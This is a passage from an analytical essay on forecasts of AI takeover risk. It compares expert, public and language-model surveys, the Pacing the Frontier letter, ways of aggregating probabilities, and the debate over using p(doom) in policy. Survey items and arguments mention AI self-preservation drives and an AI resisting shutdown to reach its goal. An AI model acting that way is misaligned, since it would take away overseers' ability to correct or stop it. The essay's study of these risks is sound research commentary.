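Other evidence suggests that AI is speeding up research faster than even the boldest forecasters expected. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call this "very unexpected" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and calculate that it puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of their scenario *AI 2027*. But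 Naam calculates that the scenario overstates the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100.

Both could be right, because an assistant that often fails can still speed up a research team a great deal if the team can easily notice failures and try again. But METR's estimate is less certain than a benchmark score, and it covers one company, which had METR redact some of the evidence. Lifland and his colleagues have also moved their predicted dates, later during 2025 and earlier in 2026.

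The record is a good reason to doubt experts who say AI won't be able to do some well-defined intellectual task for decades, especially one where a computer can check the answer. It is a weaker reason to expect AI to spread quickly through ordinary jobs. The revenue forecast was too low, but revenue measures what customers pay for AI, not how much of their work it can do.

### What accuracy says about takeover

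The Forecasting Research Institute hoped to learn from the 2022 tournament whether the people who best forecast near-term events were more or less worried about extinction. So far, it has found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. Participants who were good at predicting other people's answers gave much lower estimates of extinction risk, but those who were good at predicting events did not.

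Nobody can score forecasts of takeover directly, because there has never been one. Even the tournament's forecasts for 2030 will reveal little. Superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by then, and AI experts gave 0.35%. Suppose someone thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right, and 2030 passes without such a catastrophe. The probability that the superforecasters had the better estimate rises from 50% to only

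0.9999 ÷ (0.9999 + 0.9965) ≈ 50.1%.

Both groups expected the same thing, so seeing it happen hardly favours either.

In the AI Digest survey, forecasters estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' risks during 2025. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Epoch AI found that forecasters had underestimated how much AI could help non-experts with CBRN weapons. OpenAI's ratings describe what a model could do or help someone do, so they bear on whether an AI would have the means to take over, but not on whether it would try or succeed.

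The record of capability forecasts can still indirectly affect an estimate of the danger. LEAP's experts thought a catastrophe much more likely if progress is rapid. Someone who agrees, and who concludes from past misses that rapid progress is more likely than they had thought, should raise their overall estimate of the risk. But no forecast that has come due tests whether rapid progress would be that dangerous.

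## Why groups of experts differ, and what the probabilities mean

Nobody can yet check the accuracy of a forecast of AI takeover, so people tend to pick an estimate by deciding whose opinion counts. That choice matters because, on fairly similar questions about catastrophe, one group typically answers 5% and another about 50%.

### Four groups and nearly the same question

The usual benchmark is the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Three other groups have since answered a very similar question.

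In February 2026, the organisers of a small summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. Fifty-nine let the organisers publish their answers. In March, a Harvard audience answered a version of ESPAI's question before and after hearing Nate Soares speak about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people came, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports results for the 89 people whose answers to the two surveys could be matched. In November, Kauk gave ESPAI's question word for word to 241 AI models from 33 developers (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026).

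| Group | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Language models, November 2026 | 241 | 10% | 10.2% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 | 25% | 34.1% |
| Harvard audience before the talk, March 2026 | 89 | 40–60% | 50.5% |

The Harvard audience chose from seven ranges, so the median answer is a range. The mean is calculated as if everyone who picked 40–60%, for example, had answered 50%.

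The questions differed more than they appear to in the table. The summit question did not mention AI. One attendee wrote that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. Others said they would count disempowerment only if human values had also lost their influence on the future. People answering the Harvard question had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which rules out one of the main ways a disaster might be avoided. Undecided people may also have chosen 40–60% because it was the middle range listed.

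The effect of these differences is hard to judge. Mean answers across ESPAI's randomly assigned versions differed by only about five percentage points, but the odds format in the 2022 tournament's public survey lowered answers by a factor of 750,000.

Selection probably matters more here. People seldom work on a danger they consider negligible, or go to talks about it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 30% and the other 900 put it at 2%. If 30% of the worried researchers and 1% of the rest go into AI safety, the new field has 30 worried members and nine unworried ones. The median estimate is then 30% in the new field and 2% in the whole profession, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

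Although the summit's attendees were a selected group, their answers still ranged from 5% to 95%, and the middle half ran from 14% to 50%. Their 25% is also not an estimate of the chance of AI takeover. When the organisers asked where the field should direct more effort, 43 of the 59 wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, while opinion leaned slightly towards less work on takeover by misaligned AI. They may have been choosing the problems they thought others were neglecting, rather than those they thought more likely. One reader of the results also objected that the organisers had mostly invited people with a shared outlook, which the reader guessed represented about 30% of the thinking on these risks.

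The Harvard audience offers a rough test of whether knowledge affects people's estimates, because everyone there had chosen to come and had seen the same question. Before the talk, people who had read a great deal about the danger did not give significantly different estimates from people who had read little. Their reasons for attending seem to have mattered more than their prior knowledge, though a modest effect of knowledge could easily go unnoticed among 89 people.

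The language models' answers were much closer together than the researchers', with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70%. The 241 models should not be counted as independent experts, because all of them learned from text that people wrote, which may well have included ESPAI's results. Surveys, experts or forecasters came up in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk considers the answers unlikely to be independent judgements. It is harder to explain by repetition of published estimates why the typical answer rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. The higher estimates might reflect information that the more capable models have about their own abilities, or differences in how developers trained them. Kauk suggests testing this by keeping published estimates out of a model's training data.

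### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

Before the interviews about automated AI research, Severin Field ran a survey on the beliefs behind people's estimates, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 PhD students, some 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from a fellowship programme Field was also in. About 10% replied, giving a sample of 111. Two-thirds of respondents were academics, about a sixth worked in industry, and fewer than a tenth were safety researchers.

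Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The last three columns give average ratings.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
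| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found two clusters of opinion. People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two and to want advanced AI sooner. Field calls this view "AI as a controllable tool". People in the other cluster, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", tended to agree with the last two statements and to want advanced AI built later or never.

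The clusters are only tendencies, and experts don't divide cleanly between them. Field's diagram of the clusters includes correlations as weak as 0.25, where 1 would mean that one answer perfectly predicts another. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both, which is consistent because a risk can deserve concern and still be overstated.

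Field also asked how well people knew some AI safety terms. Instrumental convergence is central to arguments about power-seeking AI, but 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that answer (0.23² ≈ 0.05). The contrast was sharper for "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew that term well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

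### Does learning about the danger cause concern?

Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. This is plausible, because someone who has never heard the argument that an AI might resist being switched off in order to reach its goal will naturally think an off switch is enough.

But the same correlation would appear if concern came first. A researcher who finds AI alarming reads about it and picks up the vocabulary, while a colleague who thinks the danger is science fiction doesn't bother. In that case, teaching the colleague the terms wouldn't make them more worried. The safety researchers in the sample may also explain part of the correlation, since they learn the terms at work and probably chose the work because they were worried.

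An experiment can separate the two explanations, and Field's survey included a small one. Respondents read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including a passage by Stuart Russell on alignment, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift could have been due to chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, and the reading took less than five minutes, so the result rules out little more than a large, quick effect of reading.

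The Harvard talk, conversation and questions lasted about an hour and had a clearer effect. Of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The whole audience's median rose to the 60–80% range. This is weak evidence that learning about the subject causes concern, because the newcomers had heard mainly from an advocate of one side, although the moderator raised counterarguments. An hour with a persuasive sceptic might have lowered their estimates by just as much. The speaker also co-wrote the study, so the audience may have felt some pressure to agree with him.

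The best evidence against ignorance as a general explanation for why experts differ comes from the sceptics in the 2023 debate on AI risk. After eight weeks of studying the other side's arguments, the median sceptic still put the risk at about 0.1%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by the research organisation RAND, likewise finds that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. An introduction to the subject can probably influence people who have no settled view, but it seems to have little effect on those who do.

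### Experts and the public

Knowing about AI is also different from knowing the arguments about takeover. In a Pew Research Center comparison published in April 2025, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The experts know more about what AI can do, but many of them also earn their living from it, and the comparison cannot show which of these makes them more hopeful.

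A Swedish survey, reported in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025), offers some evidence on knowledge. It invited a random sample of 4,046 adults in 2024, and 1,026 took part. Of these, 33.9% thought AI would lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control, but only 28.4% thought it would lead to machines that could do every type of job as well as people. Some respondents may have pictured a machine that was excellent at strategy but bad at manual work such as plumbing, or they may not have compared their two answers.

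The researchers sorted respondents in Sweden into three groups: optimists, people with mixed feelings, and people who expected AI to change little. Only 11% of the optimists expected uncontrollable superintelligence, compared with 65% of those with mixed feelings. Self-rated knowledge of AI did not significantly predict which of these two groups a respondent was in. People who rated their knowledge highly were mainly less likely to think that AI would change little. Self-rated knowledge was therefore linked to expecting AI to have large effects, but not to any particular view of whether people would stay in control.

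The Swedish 33.9% and the summit's mean of 34.1% measure different things, although they are nearly equal. The Swedish figure is the share of people who answered yes, some of whom may have been barely convinced, and the summit figure is an average of probabilities.

### What a signature shows

Open letters are the most visible form of expert opinion and the hardest to quantify. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

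The statement gives no probability, so someone who thinks extinction is 50% likely can sign it, as can someone who thinks it is 0.1% likely but would be so terrible that governments should work to prevent it. No one knows how many researchers read it and declined to sign. Polls with the same wording do record disagreement, but their results depend heavily on who is asked. About 70% of American voters agreed with the statement in 2023, about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024, and 93% of Soares's audience did before he spoke.

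In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) finds it paradoxical that some of the most aggressive developers of AI signed a warning about extinction. One explanation is that each expects rivals to build the technology anyway. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from July 2026, makes this argument openly, warning that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It does not ask anyone to slow down now (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

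The signatories are employees of AI companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the day of publication, has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic's staff provided 533, OpenAI's 330, Google's 191 and Meta's 62. The companies differ in size, and signing was easier at some than at others, so these numbers can't be used to rank the workforces by how worried they are. Anthropic had itself called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so its employees were largely agreeing with their employer.

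The 70 public comments show that a signature reveals little about a person's estimate. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely but considered the risk of catastrophe high enough to prepare for. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that slowing AI down could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* concludes from such comments that the signatories don't agree with one another.

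The letter shows that some chief scientists and founders of AI companies worry that their field's research could advance faster than people can control it. Some of them could lose a great deal of money from a slowdown. The letter cannot show how common this worry is among their colleagues.

### Personal p(doom) figures

Some experts state their own probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, informally called p(doom). Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero.

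Lists of such numbers can mislead because the numbers are defined differently. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has given more than 10% for human extinction within a decade, while the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving has given 50%, conditional on someone building superintelligence. Paul Christiano has given about 50% for all the ways humanity might irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% for AI takeover. Hinton has given more than 50% as his own impression and 10–20% after taking other people's opinions into account.

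These figures are evidence of what the individuals think, but not of how common their views are, because journalists and interviewers choose whom to ask. A researcher who gives a probability of 99% is more newsworthy than one who has never thought about the question.

### One figure from many answers

Even a well-designed survey of a well-chosen group needs a way to turn many answers into one. Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The median is 5% and the mean is 15.2%. Some forecasters prefer a third summary, the geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, one first converts each probability p into odds,

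odds = p ÷ (1 − p),

so that 60% becomes 1.5 and 10% becomes about 0.111. One then multiplies the five odds and takes the fifth root:

(0.0010 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.1111 × 1.5)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0389.

Converting the odds back to a probability gives 0.0389 ÷ 1.0389, or about 3.7%. The same five opinions could therefore be reported as 4%, 5% or 15%. The summaries are also sensitive to different experts' answers, as the table shows when one expert's answer moves further from the rest.

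| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 60% | 5% | 15.2% | 3.7% |
| The lowest changes to 0.001% | 5% | 15.2% | 1.5% |
| The highest changes to 90% | 5% | 21.2% | 5.3% |

Neither change affects the median. If the most confident optimist says one in a hundred thousand instead of one in a thousand, the mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean falls by more than half.

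Each method suits a different belief about the experts. If exactly one of the five is right and nobody knows which, the mean is the correct probability to act on, because there is a one-in-five chance that the risk is 60%. The geometric mean makes more sense if all five have weighed the same evidence with errors that multiply, so that being ten times too high is as likely as being ten times too low. However, a single answer of 0% makes the result zero regardless of the other answers, and a single answer of 100% makes it infinite. ESPAI's respondents gave both, so an analyst would have to alter those answers before calculating the geometric mean.

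In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for a competition on AI forecasts, Bates argues that means mislead when estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate of the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, while the competition's sponsor had treated 7% to 35% as the plausible range. In the online discussion of the essay, one commenter defended the geometric mean of odds as a sound default but accepted that there was also a reasonable argument for simple means.

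The choice between the median and the mean can reverse a comparison. The language models' median probability was twice that of the AI researchers, but their mean was more than a third lower, because hardly any model gave the very high answers that some researchers did.

### How surveys get misreported

A summary can also misdescribe a correct figure. The abstract of Field's paper reports that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but according to the results, 21% knew it well or fairly well. Since 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, at least 37% had heard of it, and the true share is higher by the percentage who had heard only the name. Anyone who reads only the abstract will think the experts were less familiar with the concept than they said they were, and Field uses that unfamiliarity to explain their lack of concern.

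Field's introduction also gives 2061 as the date by which ESPAI's median expert expected machines to surpass people. That date comes from the 2016 survey, but the paper Field cites for it reports the 2023 survey, which found 2047.

The RAND report makes a subtler mistake about the same survey. ESPAI's date for the full automation of labour is 69 years later than its date for machines that can do every task. Both questions were only about feasibility, so the gap is an inconsistency, but the report explains it by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment.

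### The case against using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that even accurately reported probabilities should not guide governments. They say a probability alone is not a reason to act. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act on it without seeing their evidence. A government that restricts what people may do has to justify the restriction to those who disagree, so it must be able to explain the probability behind it.

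Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability of extinction by AI. The first is past experience. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from thousands of similar drivers, but there is no comparable set of cases for extinction by AI. People have suggested the extinction of animals and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither is evidence of whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The second is a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they know how often small ones hit the Earth and understand the physics of an impact, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI development and politics. That leaves the third, personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

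Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other questions, even a good one, can't ordinarily show whether the forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, and the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Showing reliably that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

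Narayanan and Kapoor also see reasons to expect these estimates to be exaggerated. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and some communities treat a high p(doom) as a sign of commitment. Some scoring rules give an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to err upwards. Policymakers may misread the resulting estimates. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label for a figure about a thousand times lower.

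They do think forecasts of AI's performance and economic effects can be useful, because people can check them. They want governments to respond to existential risk with policies that would help even if the danger is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development.

### The case that every policy is a guess

Katja Grace writes in ESPAI's FAQ that there is no alternative to guessing. A government that speeds up a technology is betting that the benefits outweigh the dangers, and one that regulates it is betting the opposite. She argues, in a text published by AI Impacts, that where no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever has to decide. She treats the numbers as rough estimates and a reason for more careful study.

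An early commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restricting AI would be unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. The commenter agreed that policies should help if the risk is negligible, but asked whether they shouldn't also help if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that anyone who wants to limit other people's freedom carries the burden of proof. That is a reasonable principle for government, but one could equally place the burden on the companies that create the danger, as drug regulators do when they require evidence of safety before a medicine goes on sale.

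Their argument about track records is strongest if the true risk is tiny, because we could not detect the error of a forecaster who says 1% when the risk is one in a million. If the risk is 20%, the argument is weaker, though the lack of comparable past cases remains a serious problem. They also write that if we trust anyone, it should be the superforecasters rather than the AI experts. Results from the 2022 tournament have since weakened that advice, because the two groups were about equally accurate overall and the superforecasters did worse on AI.

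Grace's argument shows that decision-makers should state their guesses openly, but not that a survey average is more accurate than those guesses. Averaging cancels errors only when people make different ones. If most AI researchers overrate the importance of their field, or most have never thought about takeover, then surveying 20,000 of them instead of 20 will make the average more precise but won't remove the error they share.

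### How precise a number a decision needs

A comment on the newsletter of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggests starting from the decision instead, because p(doom) matters only as it relates to specific choices. For a given policy, one can calculate how high the risk would have to be for the policy to be worth its cost:

break-even risk = cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × loss from the catastrophe).

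Take a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and count the loss at $100 trillion, which is less than a year of the world's economic output. Suppose that independent audits of AI companies would cost $10 billion and remove a tenth of the risk. They are worth it if the risk is above

$10 billion ÷ (0.1 × $100 trillion) = 0.1%.

Suppose also that a long pause in AI development would cost $2 trillion and remove a fifth of the risk. The break-even risk is then 10%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at about 2%, and AI experts at 12%. Both groups should support the audits despite their different estimates. They should disagree about the pause, and that decision depends on an estimate that changes with who is asked, how the question is worded and how the answers are averaged.

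The policy numbers here are invented, but the pattern is general. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is strongest for measures that require large sacrifices and whose break-even probability falls within the range of expert estimates. Grace's reply also applies to these measures, because a government that rejects the pause is implicitly guessing that the risk is below 10%, or that a pause would not work. For measures that require little sacrifice, the probability could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing whether the measure is worthwhile.

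The calculation also depends on how much of the risk a policy would remove, which a single p(doom) doesn't show. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubted that anyone could define what the risk would be without safety measures, since companies already try to make their products controllable to sell them. The RAND report recommends asking for forecasts that assume different policies, so a government can see what its choice would change. The 2025 Delphi study came close to this by asking about each risk with and without new measures, but it described the measures too briefly for a government to know which to adopt.

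RAND's researchers also recommend that governments prepare for a range of scenarios, as defence planners do for wars they consider unlikely, and agree in advance on what would make them reconsider. Their examples include AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or automating more than half of AI research. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* similarly appeals to people with different estimates, because developing tools to slow AI down costs far less than using them. Dawn Song of Meta wrote in her comment on the letter that building this capacity is not the same as deciding whether to use it. That decision would again require judging how dangerous AI had become, but with more evidence about the systems of the time.
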